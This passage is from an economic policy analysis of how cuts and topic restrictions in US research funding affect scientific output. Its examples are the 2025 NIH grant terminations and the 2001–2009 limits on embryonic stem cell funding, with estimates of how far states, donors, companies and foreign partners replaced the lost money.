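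The three counts give a rough range for e. If a 40 percent cut had prevented all 65 drugs in the middle count, it would have removed 12 percent of new drugs, which implies an elasticity of about 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.06 for the 14 drugs and 1.3 for the 286. These elasticities are relative to NIH's budget, which is only part of the money behind a new drug, and they hold only if nobody else would have paid for the research.

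The study also leaves out things that would raise the estimate. It does not cover vaccines, gene therapies or medical devices, and it cannot trace a drug to a discovery that contributed only by leading to another discovery. It also omits the work of people who would not have become scientists if the NIH had been smaller.

Budget increases and cuts may not give the same elasticity. NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, and Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, describes the effects as mixed. An increase may not raise output until new people are hired and laboratories set up, while a cut disrupts existing teams.

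### The cost of changing topic

A scientist who loses money for one topic could in principle move to another. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money this takes, using NIH's invitations for applications on particular subjects. Scientists who apply gain a chance of a grant but have to move some distance from their earlier work, so Myers compared the money on offer with how far they were willing to move.

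In a 2019 article for the London School of Economics (LSE), Myers wrote that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to accept a 30 percent change in research direction. NIH's common types of grant all pay far less. An earlier version of the study, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes, found that even a fairly small change required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

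Yet the 2019 article also describes changes of 30 percent as common in the data. Scientists evidently often change direction for their own reasons, so the $4 million is better understood as the price of getting them to make a change that someone else wants.

This suggests that many scientists under a restriction will first look for other money to continue the same work. But Myers studied scientists who could keep their topic and still compete for ordinary grants. Under a restriction, keeping the topic may mean having no federal money at all, so a scientist might agree to switch without the large payment that would otherwise be needed. When scientists switch, the restricted topic loses all their output, while the new topic gains somewhat less at first because they have to learn new methods and perhaps buy new equipment. If the rule ends after a few years, switching back takes time and money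 for the same reasons.

### The grant terminations of 2025 and 2026

Between February and August 2025, NIH terminated 2,291 active grants worth $5.08 billion and withdrew the unspent $2.45 billion (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*). It froze another 1,534 grants. Some of the terminations resembled topic restrictions, because NIH objected to research it associated with diversity or gender identity. Others had more to do with the institution, and Harvard alone accounted for 637 of the terminated grants.

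In June 2025 a federal court ruled some of the grant terminations "arbitrary and capricious." The watchdog Grant Witness estimates that by August 2026 NIH had disrupted nearly 5,800 grants, and that court orders and settlements had helped restore about 4,550 of them, more than three-quarters (Deng, 2026, *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*).

Scientists reported a slower recovery. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the news site STAT, 35 percent said all their funding had returned after initial cuts, 26 percent said some had, and 27 percent said none had (Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026)). The survey predates the August count, and a grant can count as restored before the laboratory receives the money.

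The clearest effects so far are on staff. In a Boston Globe survey of 367 NIH grantees in Massachusetts, one-third said they had laid off workers, and a majority had delayed hiring (Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*). Scientists who had suffered losses may have been more likely to answer. Even laboratories that kept their grants shrank. Bradley Moore, an oceanographer in San Diego, told Deng that because of funding delays, he had let his team shrink from 18 people to 12 and hired one postdoctoral researcher instead of the usual four.

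The number of lead scientists with NIH funding fell 4.0 percent, from 52,137 in 2024 to 50,043 in 2025, the first decline in a decade, according to CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*. Some of the scientists no longer counted may still be working with other money.

Jaramillo and Harkness (2026), in *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations*, found 405 affected fellowships for doctoral students. In late 2025, 183 of these were still terminated, 186 had possibly been reinstated, and most of the rest remained frozen. Only 82 of the 405 projects focused on diversity or on sexual and gender minorities. Fifty-five major research universities also admitted 15 percent fewer doctoral students for fall 2026 than a year earlier, according to Deng. The terminations explain only part of that decline, which reflects uncertainty about all federal funding.

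The damage a funding cut does to a clinical trial can depend on its timing. NIH terminated grants for 383 of the 11,008 trials it was funding between late February and mid-August 2025, or 3.5 percent. These trials had enrolled more than 74,000 people (CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations disrupt hundreds of clinical trials*). In infectious disease, the share was above 14 percent (Axios' *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients* (2025)). About 36 percent of the affected trials had finished collecting data, while more than a third were still recruiting (Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH Research Grant Terminations Disrupted Nearly 400 Active Clinical Trials* (2025)). A team with complete data may still be able to publish a result, but one that stops halfway through recruitment may have too few patients to learn anything, even though it has already spent much of its money.

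The effect on the number of papers is still unclear. In economics, Rohner and colleagues found that American output of working papers fell relative to British output after 2025, and fell further for papers on gender, race or the environment, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. Biomedical papers take longer to appear, so a count in 2026 would mostly reflect experiments done before the terminations.

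It would also be hard to calculate e from these events, because NIH's total spending did not fall and money instead moved from some research projects to others. The agency provided $27.17 billion in the year to September 2025, slightly more than the year before, according to health department figures in Deng's article. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) describes the same pattern in one specialty, where total funding was similar in both years but its makeup changed greatly.

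### Projections of further losses

Several widely quoted figures on the damage are projections. Oliveira and colleagues estimate a loss of about $6.3 billion by multiplying the $2.45 billion in withdrawn funding by $2.56, the estimated economic activity produced by each NIH dollar. They present this as a benchmark rather than a verified outcome. The total also includes money from many grants that have since been reinstated, and it measures economic activity, which can fall without an equal fall in discoveries.

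*The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (Brown, 2026) models how a 40 percent cut in federal research funding would affect 146 engineering schools. Congress has rejected this cut. Brown treats faculty members with less than $100,000 a year in research spending as largely inactive. The number of schools where at least half the faculty fall below that line rises from 26 to 69 in the main version of the model, but only to 36 in another version.

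The model makes the strong assumption that grants are spread among the faculty of every school as they are among engineers at Boston University. But it illustrates how e could be greater than 1. If a research group needs a minimum amount of money to function, a cut that pushes many groups below that minimum could reduce output by a larger percentage than it reduces funding.

### Why a topic ban differs from a general cut

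Suppose a laboratory has two federal grants of $250,000 a year, one for a restricted topic and one for a permitted topic. Halving both grants costs the laboratory $250,000 a year and might roughly halve its work on each topic. A ban on the first topic costs the same amount but stops all the laboratory's federally funded work on that topic, while the other project continues.

The second grant therefore protects the scientist more than the restricted research. In Tham's study, laboratories with several grants could pay staff from another grant until the late money arrived, and then carry on. Under a ban, the scientist can keep the staff but has to give them other work. Keeping them still helps if the rule ends, because a team that stayed together can return to the topic sooner than one that broke up.

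The two kinds of cut also remove different projects. When a budget shrinks, an agency can drop the proposals that reviewers liked least, as the 40 percent study assumes. A ban removes the best projects on a topic along with the worst, so the research lost per dollar may be more valuable. But the agency can spend the freed money on other subjects, so total scientific output may hardly fall even if research on the restricted topic drops sharply.

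The loss in output also depends on whether a restriction cancels current grants or only refuses new ones. Scientists had already spent about half the money in the grants that NIH terminated in 2025. If much of a project's value comes from its final results, canceling it halfway could destroy more than half of its value. Refusing only new grants would avoid this waste, though the restriction would take several years to have its full effect.

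### How much the answer depends on e

In the earlier example, other funders replaced 60 percent of the stopped money and the field lost 8 percent of its budget. If nobody had replaced any of it, the field would have lost 20 percent. The table shows the fall in output for different values of e. It also shows how late a result would arrive if it had been ten years away and the rule lasted the whole time. The values 0.06, 0.3 and 1.3 come from the three drug counts, and 0.7 is the value in the original example.

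| e | Fall in output, 60% replaced | Delay | Fall in output, none replaced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.5% | under 1 month | 1.2% | 1.5 months |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 3 months | 6% | 8 months |
| 0.7 | 5.6% | 7 months | 14% | 20 months |
| 1.0 | 8.0% | 10 months | 20% | 30 months |
| 1.3 | 10.4% | 14 months | 26% | 42 months |

So the same loss of money could delay a result by a few weeks or by more than a year. For a long restriction on laboratory research, a value near 1 is easier to defend than one near zero, because roughly four-fifths of a typical small laboratory's spending goes to the people who do the work. A low value is more plausible for a short restriction, or for research that can continue with existing data and little money.

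Lasting staff losses add to these delays. The earlier estimate of under three months for a four-year rule assumed that research recovered as soon as the rule ended. If recovery instead took another five years at a steady rate, the delay would be a little over four months.

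## The United States limits on embryonic stem cell funding, 2001 to 2009

From August 2001 to March 2009, the US government funded research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from lines that already existed when the policy began. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so many laboratories can share it. Scientists could still study newer lines with private, state or foreign money. Researchers have since compared American and foreign publications to see whether the limits slowed the field. Most find some American lag in the first few years, but they disagree about how large it was and how long it lasted.

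### What the policy allowed

In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells (hESCs). Deriving a line of these cells destroys an embryo, and since 1995 the Dickey-Wicker Amendment had barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Thomson instead used money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

The amendment did not clearly cover research on cells that someone else had derived. In 1999 a government lawyer concluded that federal agencies could fund such research, and in August 2000 NIH published guidelines and invited proposals. The incoming Bush administration put the proposals on hold while it considered its own policy.

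President Bush announced the funding policy on 9 August 2001. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) describes it as a compromise that surprised many scientists. The government would fund research on existing stem cell lines, including foreign ones, but would not pay anyone to develop or study new lines. The policy did not limit private, state or local funding.

Many scientists wanted to use both the approved stem cell lines and newer ones. Those who had federal grants for the approved lines and other money for the newer ones had to run two physically and organizationally separate laboratories. Part of any private gift meant to replace federal money therefore had to pay for a second set of rooms and equipment, which left less for research.

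NIH approved 78 stem cell lines, but only 21 proved suitable for research and scientists actively used only four, according to earlier work cited by Moon and Cho (2014) in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*. Furman and colleagues add that mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, which made them less useful for treating patients.

### A restriction compared with what?

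The policy also began the first regular federal funding for hESC research. The Clinton administration had invited applications but never made a grant. By 2005 the federal government was spending about $24 million a year on hESCs, out of roughly $550 million for all stem cell research. NIH alone spent $88 million on hESCs in fiscal year 2008.

Bush's 2001 policy was a restriction compared with what scientists had expected in 2000, when many had counted on wider support under the Clinton guidelines. By the summer of 2001, some feared that Bush would refuse to fund the research at all, and the policy was generous by comparison. The studies below mostly avoid choosing between these baselines by comparing the progress of American hESC research with that of American research in a similar field that had no special limits. Their estimates therefore measure the effect of the limits relative to ordinary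 funding, and would be misleading if read as a comparison with no federal funding.

President Obama lifted the limits on 9 March 2009. NIH issued new guidelines in July and approved the first additional lines in December. According to NIH, it had approved 503 lines by January 2026. It then paused its review of new lines and asked for comments until April on whether other cell types could replace hESCs. Scientists with NIH grants may keep using the approved lines. The 2009 reversal allowed NIH funding for studying new lines, but an older limit still prevents scientists from using NIH money to derive them.

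### A steep fall and a partial recovery

Furman and colleagues began with 16 influential hESC papers from a list NIH published in June 2001. They counted the citations to these papers in each year up to 2007 and recorded whether each citing paper's corresponding author worked in the United States. Scientists usually cite the work they build on, so the counts indicate how much research followed from the first discoveries.

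For comparison, Furman and colleagues used 51 papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off individual genes. Like hESC research, RNAi was an American-led breakthrough in cell biology in 1998, but it faced no political restrictions, and few scientists could easily move between the two fields. Their difference-in-differences estimates show how far American hESC research fell below where it would have been had it kept pace with foreign research as well as American RNAi research did.

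| Year | American hESC research relative to the expected level | Clear at the usual 5 percent level? |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 15% below | No |
| 1999 | 36% below | No |
| 2000 | 11% below | No |
| 2001 | 51% below | Yes |
| 2002 | 58% below | Yes |
| 2003 | 60% below | Yes |
| 2004 | 33% below | Yes |
| 2005 | 26% below | Yes |
| 2006 | 34% below | Yes |
| 2007 | 21% below | No |

When the researchers grouped the years, the gap was 59 percent in 2002–2003 and 29 percent in 2004–2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a gap, but it may not have closed. The best estimate was still 21 percent, and the data were consistent with anything from almost half below the expected level to a fifth above it.

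The 2001 figure counts against the claim that the policy caused the fall, because Bush announced the policy in August and scientists must have started most of that year's papers before then. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the November 2000 election had already discouraged research, and they accept that this uncertainty may have mattered more than the policy itself. The 1999 estimate could be due to chance, but it is also slight evidence that American hESC research trailed even before the election.

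The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues compared the core papers with others from the same issues of the same journals, the gap was 46 percent in 2002–2003 and 22 percent in 2004–2007. When they compared them with research on adult and animal stem cells, the gap was 36 percent in the first period and disappeared in the second.

They distrust the comparison with other stem cells because American scientists could have switched from hESCs to those cells when the limits took effect. But switching would have increased American output in the comparison field and made the gap look larger, so it cannot explain why the gap was smaller. The gap may have been smaller because the limits also held back other stem cell research, since many laboratories used several kinds of cell. American stem cell research may also have been falling behind for reasons unrelated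 to the policy.

### Who recovered

The average fall was about 33 percent at the 25 top-ranked American universities and 46 percent at other American institutions. The top universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but recovered almost completely. The others began to fall behind in 2001 and had recovered only partly by 2007.

Interviews by Furman and colleagues suggest that the leading universities found private money more easily. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Several of its scientists kept separate laboratories for hESC work. A less wealthy university might have struggled to pay for a duplicate laboratory even if a donor had covered the experiments.

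Papers by all-American teams also fell more than papers coauthored by American and foreign scientists. The international papers dropped in 2001, but the study finds no effect on them after that year. An American on an international team could leave work on newer cell lines to a partner abroad and do the rest in the United States.

### Studies that find little lasting loss

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. The United States accounted for 34 percent of them, compared with 31 percent of papers on other stem cells and 34 percent of papers on RNA interference. The researchers conclude that the funding limits had no significant effect on the total amount of American human embryonic stem cell research, although they see a lag in the early 2000s.

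*Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) included only papers that reported original experiments with these cells. American groups produced 41.2 percent of the papers from 2002 to 2006 and 41.6 percent from 2007 to 2011. Other scientists also cited the American papers more often than average. This is good evidence that the United States did not fall steadily further behind. It cannot show whether the policy caused an initial drop, because both periods came after the policy began.

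Moon and Cho divided 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 into subfields and found an effect of the funding limits in only one, the derivation of new stem cell lines. The American share of all human embryonic stem cell papers rose from 22 percent in 1998–2001 to 30 percent in 2002–2005, while the American share of RNA interference papers fell from 47 to 39 percent. But the American share of papers related to deriving new lines fell from 25 to 14 percent, before rising to 27 percent in 2006–2008.

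These percentages are based on small numbers of papers. The United States had two derivation papers in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. If its share of derivation papers in 2002–2005 had matched its share of all hESC papers, it would have had about 11 instead of five. Moon and Cho calculate that a shortfall this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The comparison with the years before the policy is much weaker because the United States had only two derivation papers in those years.

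Moon and Cho regard derivation as the subfield that the policy hit directly. But the Dickey-Wicker Amendment had already ruled out federal money for derivation. The policy withheld federal money for studying the new lines, so a laboratory that derived one could share it with fewer American colleagues, which gave it less reason to do the work.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What it counts | Main comparison | American result |
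|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | Citations to 16 early hESC papers, 1996–2007 | RNAi | 59% below expected in 2002–2003, 29% below in 2004–2007 |
| Vakili and colleagues | Papers about hESCs, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells and RNAi | 34% share, against 31% and 34% |
| Moon and Cho | Papers about hESCs by subfield, 1998–2008 | RNAi, and one subfield with another | Higher share overall, temporary fall in derivation |
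| Löser and colleagues | Papers reporting hESC experiments, 2002–2011 | Earlier and later years | Steady share of about 41% |

Scientists can cite an early hESC paper without working with the cells, so citations cover a wider area of research than papers with hESC experiments do. Citations are also more numerous, which makes their yearly figures more reliable. Furman and colleagues recorded more than 1,600 citations by American authors from 2002 to 2007, while Löser and colleagues found only 185 American papers with hESC experiments from 2002 to 2006. Papers with experiments are closer to the work that the policy restricted, but there were very few in the years when the citation gap was largest. Löser and colleagues counted 31 worldwide in 2003, 14 of them American.

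Vakili and colleagues' sample of 1,847 papers includes only 42 from the first five years after Thomson's discovery. Even if the policy had prevented half the American papers in those years, the American share for the whole period would barely have changed.

The choice of RNAi as a comparison is also open to dispute. Löser and colleagues point out that a molecular biologist can take up RNAi with ordinary skills and materials, while hESCs are hard to obtain and keep alive. The two fields might therefore have spread across the world at different speeds even without the American policy. This objection does not establish which way the estimate is wrong. If RNAi spread abroad more easily, the American share of RNAi research should have fallen faster, and the comparison would understate the effect of the hESC limits.

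Leaving out the ten countries that Vakili and colleagues class as having tight hESC rules makes their figures more comparable. Those countries produced little hESC research, which raised the share of everyone else, including the United States. Among the remaining countries, the United States produced about 39 percent of hESC papers, about 40 percent of papers on other stem cells from the same years, and 48 percent of papers on RNAi. So American hESC research looks normal compared with other stem cell research and weak compared with RNAi, as Furman and colleagues also found for 2004–2007. Much of the disagreement about the later years is about which field hESC research would have resembled without the funding limits.

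### What happened to world output

None of these studies can measure how much hESC research the world lost, because research that moved abroad also widens the gap between countries. If American scientists would have produced 40 of every 100 hESC papers without the limits, a 59 percent relative fall could mean that the world lost about 24 papers, or that the research behind about 19 papers moved abroad and the world lost none.

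Furman and colleagues estimate that worldwide citations to the core hESC papers rose 8 percent relative to RNAi in 2002–2007, but the true change could have been anywhere from a fall of more than 40 percent to a doubling. Löser and colleagues counted 31 papers worldwide reporting hESC experiments in 2003 and 430 in 2011. A new field with such promising uses would probably have grown quickly anyway, so this growth does not rule out that the restrictions slowed it.

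Some foreign expansion may have been a response to the American limits. Vakili and colleagues report that scientists in China, India and Brazil told one interviewer that American reluctance gave them an opportunity. If the limits did prompt some of the expansion, r was higher than an estimate based on American money alone, but nobody has measured how much foreign research would have happened without them.

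### Countries that limited the research by law

The United States kept a much stronger position in hESC research than countries with tighter rules, a group in which Vakili and colleagues put Germany, France, Italy, Japan and six others. Together these ten countries produced 11 percent of hESC papers, but 28 percent of papers on other stem cells in the same years and 25 percent of papers on RNAi. Most of them made at least some hESC research illegal, so private donors could not step in to fund that work.

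Vakili and colleagues count Japan as tightly restricted, while Moon and Cho count it as permissive. Without Japan, the tightly restricted countries still account for a smaller share of hESC papers (about 7 percent) than of papers on other stem cells (about 19 percent).

Germany is the most useful comparison because its law also had a cutoff date. German scientists could not derive lines, but they could import and use foreign ones created before 1 January 2002, a date that Germany later moved to 1 May 2007 (*Globalization of Stem Cell Science*). At first, Germany and the US government therefore accepted lines from almost the same period. But scientists in Germany could not use newer lines even with private money, whereas Americans could look for other funding to do so. Germany's share of hESC papers was 4 percent, about half its share in the comparison fields.

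This contrast is consistent with legal limits having a stronger effect, but it does not prove that they do. Public opposition that produces a strict law may also discourage students, universities and funding agencies. Vakili and colleagues cannot separate these causes because they compare shares across the whole period, not before and after each law. German output of hESC experiments rose between 2007 and 2011 despite the country's strict law. According to Moon and Cho, Germany's derivation papers came from work with foreign partners.

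### Private money came first

Universities began looking for private money soon after the 2001 announcement. Harvard, Cornell, Johns Hopkins, Stanford, UCLA and the Sloan-Kettering cancer center each received pledges of more than $10 million. Based on such pledges and company spending, Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly equaled public funding in the years after the policy began. They warn that precise figures are hard to find. Pledged money may also take years to be spent on experiments.

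In November 2004 California voters approved Proposition 71, which provided $3 billion in state money for stem cell research over ten years through a new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM). *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* (Lomax, Hall and Lo, 2007) describes CIRM as one of the world's largest supporters of the field. The planned average of $300 million a year was more than 12 times what the federal government spent on hESC research in 2005.

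Other states soon followed. By July 2005, Connecticut had approved $100 million and New Jersey $150 million for a stem cell institute, while Illinois was considering a tax on cosmetic surgery to raise $1 billion (*Follow the Money*). In December 2005, New Jersey became the first state to award research grants, and California began in 2006. In 2007, scientists had still received only a limited part of the money that states had approved.

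State programs therefore cannot have started the recovery, which appears in the citation data in 2004. Harvard's institute is also a poor explanation for the early recovery, because it opened in 2004 and had given out less than $2 million in grants by 2005. Earlier private gifts, foreign partners, and federal grants for approved lines are more plausible explanations. The federal grants were new in 2001 and would have taken a few years to produce papers. If they contributed, part of the recovery came from money that the policy made available, and counting the whole recovery as replacement would make r too high.

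### What the states paid for

From 2007 onward, six states together spent more on human embryonic stem cell (hESC) research each year than the federal government did. *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research* (2010) describes a database of their grants built by Aaron Levine, a policy researcher at Georgia Tech. Connecticut devoted 97 percent of its grants to hESC research and California 75 percent, but New Jersey and New York devoted only 21 percent each.

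Only a fairly small part of the state-funded research was clearly ineligible for federal money, and much of the rest used lines that NIH had approved. So state spending enlarged the field but did not fully replace the work the policy had stopped. Measured in dollars, r may have exceeded 1 by the late 2000s, even though research on newer lines was still short of money.

Levine suggests that scientists had good reasons to stay with the older lines, since results are easier to compare if everyone uses the same cells and much was already known about how the early lines behaved. In *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines*, Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues (2013) found that scientists concentrated on a few lines in countries with permissive policies as well as restrictive ones. If American scientists would mostly have chosen the approved lines anyway, the policy's reach (b) was smaller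 than its wording suggests.

Vakili and colleagues compared states that began funding in 2005–2006, states that began in 2007–2008 and states that never did. All three groups followed similar trends until about 2007. The number of papers then rose quickly in the states that had funded early and declined in the states without programs. The late funders fell behind at first but recovered once their money arrived. This timing supports the view that state money increased research where states spent it. However, some of the gain may have come at the expense of other states, so adding up the states' gains could overstate national growth.

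The regional pattern outlasted the federal limits. In 2012–2013, 42 percent of American hESC papers had an author in California, compared with 18 percent of American cancer papers, according to Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states*. More than half of the Californian hESC papers acknowledged state funding. In Connecticut, which had done very little hESC research before its program, about two-thirds of hESC papers acknowledged state funding. Only about 3 percent did in Maryland and New York, and neither state had a larger share of stem cell research than its other biology research would predict.

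California's program, CIRM, probably did more than replace grants that NIH would have made. "Without George Bush, this agency would not exist," David Jensen, who writes a blog about CIRM, told KFF Health News in *The Last Decade's Culture Wars Drove Some States To Fund Stem Cell*. CIRM was still spending about $180 million a year around 2015, six years after the federal limits ended. A restriction that provokes such a reaction can leave a field with more money than it would otherwise have had, though only after several years and in the places that choose to pay.

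### Foreign partners

Moon and Cho argue that American scientists used foreign partners to get around the limits. From 1998 to 2008, 70 percent of American derivation papers had a foreign coauthor, compared with 37 percent of papers on turning hESCs into other cell types and 23 percent of RNAi papers. The partners on derivation papers also tended to work in countries with slightly more permissive rules.

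Their figures also show that this cooperation began before the policy. Ten of the 14 American hESC papers from 1998 to 2001 (71 percent) had foreign coauthors, and the share then fell to about 40 percent. In the early years only a few laboratories in the world could grow the cells, so American scientists had reason to work with those laboratories whatever the funding rules were.

Vakili and colleagues point out that American hESC scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in tightly restricted ones, but only 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields. But permissive countries also published about 4.9 times as many hESC papers as restricted countries, and about 1.5 times as many papers in the comparison fields. The pattern would have been similar if Americans had simply chosen partners according to how much each group of countries published.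 Furman and colleagues provide better evidence that foreign partners helped. They found that the number of international papers held up after 2001, while the number by all-American teams fell.

### Scientists, companies and treatments

The publication studies count papers by country or state and do not follow individual scientists, so they cannot show how many of them moved because of the limits. The growth in California could have come from people who moved there, from local scientists who changed subject or from students who entered the field. Recruitment was a goal of CIRM, which gave special awards for training and for new faculty members, according to its *California funds the most stem cell research not eligible for federal funding*. Levine says the state programs drew many scientists into the field, but was unsure in 2010 whether all of them were committed to it or whether some had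 described their existing work as stem cell research to qualify for the money.

Companies could also have taken on some of the restricted research. Geron continued to support Thomson after 2001, and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline promised Harvard's institute $25 million over five years. Moon and Cho cite Levine's earlier argument that the limits pushed scientists into companies, where they had less reason to publish. If many scientists made that move, publication counts would overstate the loss of research. The counts would more accurately reflect the loss of public knowledge, because other scientists cannot build on results that a company keeps secret.

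There is little evidence on whether the limits delayed treatments. Vakili and colleagues leave patents, licensing and drug development for future research. California's agency had ten programs in clinical trials in 2014 and expected to have 20 by the end of 2015, but the state programs had not yet produced the cures many people had hoped for. Cell therapies take so long to develop that a lag of a few years in the early 2000s would be hard to detect from the number of programs in trials.

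### Reprogrammed adult cells

In 2006 scientists at Kyoto University reported turning ordinary mouse cells into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells), which behave much like embryonic ones. They did the same with human cells in 2007 (*A Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). Because the method needs no embryos, some people might credit the American limits with encouraging it.

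The evidence for this is weak. The first results came from Japan, where the American funding policy did not apply. Japan had its own rules on hESCs, but any effect of those rules would not be due to the American policy. Scientists also had other reasons to want such cells, such as studying a disease in cells from a patient who has it.

American scientists took up iPS cells quickly. They produced 67 percent of the world's iPS papers in 2008 and 49 percent in 2011, according to Löser and colleagues, compared with about 41 percent of hESC papers. The funding limits may have made iPS cells more attractive to them, and Levine thinks that some of the later state programs, such as New York's, favored these cells. But the United States also had many well-funded biologists and some of the early successes with human cells, either of which could explain its lead.

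Research on iPS cells also depended on hESCs for some years. Of the 512 iPS papers up to 2011 that Löser and colleagues found, 392 also used hESCs, often to check that the reprogrammed cells behaved as they should. If a rule had stopped all hESC research in 2001, it might therefore have slowed the development of iPS cells, the main alternative.

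## Replacement by domestic funders

States, donors and companies funded embryonic stem cell research after the federal government limited its support. Researchers in other restricted fields have waited decades for new funders. Replacement (r) depends on what a funder would gain from the research, how much the work costs and how quickly the funder can act.

### What brings in other money

Companies usually pay for research when they expect to sell something that comes out of it. They may not recover the cost of a finding that rivals can use for free, which is how economists have long explained why companies spend too little on basic research. A company might therefore replace a public grant for a fertility treatment but not one for a study of how embryos develop.

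Foundations and voters can pay for research that will never make a profit if they sympathize with the people it might help. For example, families affected by diabetes and spinal injuries campaigned for stem cell research. But a controversial subject can attract some donors and scare off others, so the dispute that led to a restriction may also raise or lower r.

Whether other domestic funders can replace federal money depends on how much the restricted research costs, because they are small compared with the federal government. According to NCSES, nonprofit organizations pay for about 6 percent of American university research, and the federal government pays for 55 percent. If the government withdrew a tenth of its university money, nonprofits would have to nearly double their spending to replace it. They could replace the money for one small specialty much more easily.

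A foundation can add money to an existing program within months, but a state may first need a new law, a public vote, staff and a panel of reviewers. California's stem cell program made its first grants more than a year after voters approved it.

Public spending can also change how much other funders want to spend. If a company and a government agency would both fund the same experiment, the company may pay for it if the agency withdraws, in which case r is positive. But if the company relies on discoveries from publicly funded laboratories, it may have less reason to do its own research once they close, and r can be negative.

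### Scientists who just missed a grant

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), studied applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. They compared scientists whose review scores fell just above and just below the funding cutoff, who should be similar apart from the money. NIH sometimes departs from the cutoff, so they used an applicant's position relative to it to predict who received a grant.

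Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. They suggest that scientists who miss an NIH grant find other money and continue their research.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not observe all the other funding, so they could not measure how much of the result that funding explains. Some unsuccessful applicants may also have had other grants already or won NIH money in a later round.

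Even if other money explains the whole result, a funding restriction could still do significant harm. Suppose a foundation makes ten grants a year, and one goes to a scientist who has just missed an NIH grant. That scientist's output hardly changes, but another applicant loses the foundation's money. When a rule stops federal funding for a whole topic, all the affected scientists compete for the same few alternatives at once. The replacement rate is therefore likely to be higher for one unlucky scientist than for a restricted field.

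### When a whole field loses money

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied cuts to whole fields. They used records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017 and identified 61 narrow federal programs, such as one for research on cardiovascular disease, whose budgets fell by at least 40 percent in a single year and later recovered. They used difference-in-differences to compare about 1,300 people who had relied on these programs with 16,700 people in fields that had no such cut.

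Babina and colleagues found that the affected researchers' federal funding fell by 28 percent, but their total funding fell by only 14 percent. Private funding, which includes money from companies and nonprofits, rose by 15 percent across all fields, but this could easily have been due to chance. It rose by 29 percent in fields where private funding was relatively common, though this estimate is imprecise. They found no sign that states, foreign governments or the universities themselves made up for the cuts.

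These figures allow a rough estimate of r. On average, the researchers got 80 percent of their funding from the federal government. For a researcher with $100,000 in total funding, a 28 percent fall in federal funding would be $22,400, while a 14 percent fall in total funding would be $14,000. Other funders would have replaced the $8,400 difference, or 38 percent of the federal loss. But private funders supplied only about 13 percent of the average researcher's funding, so a 29 percent increase from them would have replaced only about 17 percent of the loss. The estimates may differ because the percentages are averages across researchers with very different budgets. Both estimates suggest that other funders replaced less than half of the lost federal money.

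Researchers published about 15 percent fewer papers after a funding cut, but the fall is not statistically significant when Babina and colleagues allow for the possibility that people in the same field or department had similar results. The evidence is stronger for falls in basic research, highly cited papers and papers in leading journals. The number of basic research papers fell by 26 percent, while the number of papers later cited in patents rose.

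A researcher's chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year roughly doubled, though the additional patents tended to have fewer citations and narrower uses. Companies owned more of them. In over 40 percent of cases where a company owned a researcher's patent, that company was funding the research. The contracts that Babina and colleagues examined help explain this, because they gave companies broad rights to the results, while federal grants usually let scientists publish or commercialize their findings freely. A researcher's chance of starting or joining a brand-new high-technology company fell by about 80 percent.

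A scientist who replaces a federal grant with a company contract may stay just as busy but produce fewer results that others can use, so measuring only money would miss part of the loss. Company secrecy might help a government slow progress toward a dangerous technique by making the work harder to copy, but it could also prevent outsiders from noticing how far the work has advanced.

The cuts in this study were temporary, and the programs recovered in less than three years. The researchers' own federal funding stayed lower for longer, but they could still apply for federal grants on the same subject, unlike scientists under a topic restriction. A lasting restriction could give private funders more time to respond, but they would have more lost funding to replace.

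### Public money that attracts private money

Other evidence suggests that cutting public research spending can reduce private research spending. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) used data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies. Because governments may spend more on industries that already have good prospects, the paper used changes in defense research spending, which depend more on military needs, to separate the effect of public money from the effect of those prospects.

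In the 2019 version of their paper, Moretti and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent increase in government-funded R&D raises privately funded R&D in the same industry or company by 5 to 6 percent. If a cut has the opposite effect, r is negative. Suppose the government and companies each spend $100 million a year on an industry's research. A $10 million public cut would reduce private spending by $5 million to $6 million, giving an r of about −0.5 to −0.6. If companies spent $400 million instead, the same percentages would imply a private loss of $20 million to $24 million and an r of about −2 to −2.4.

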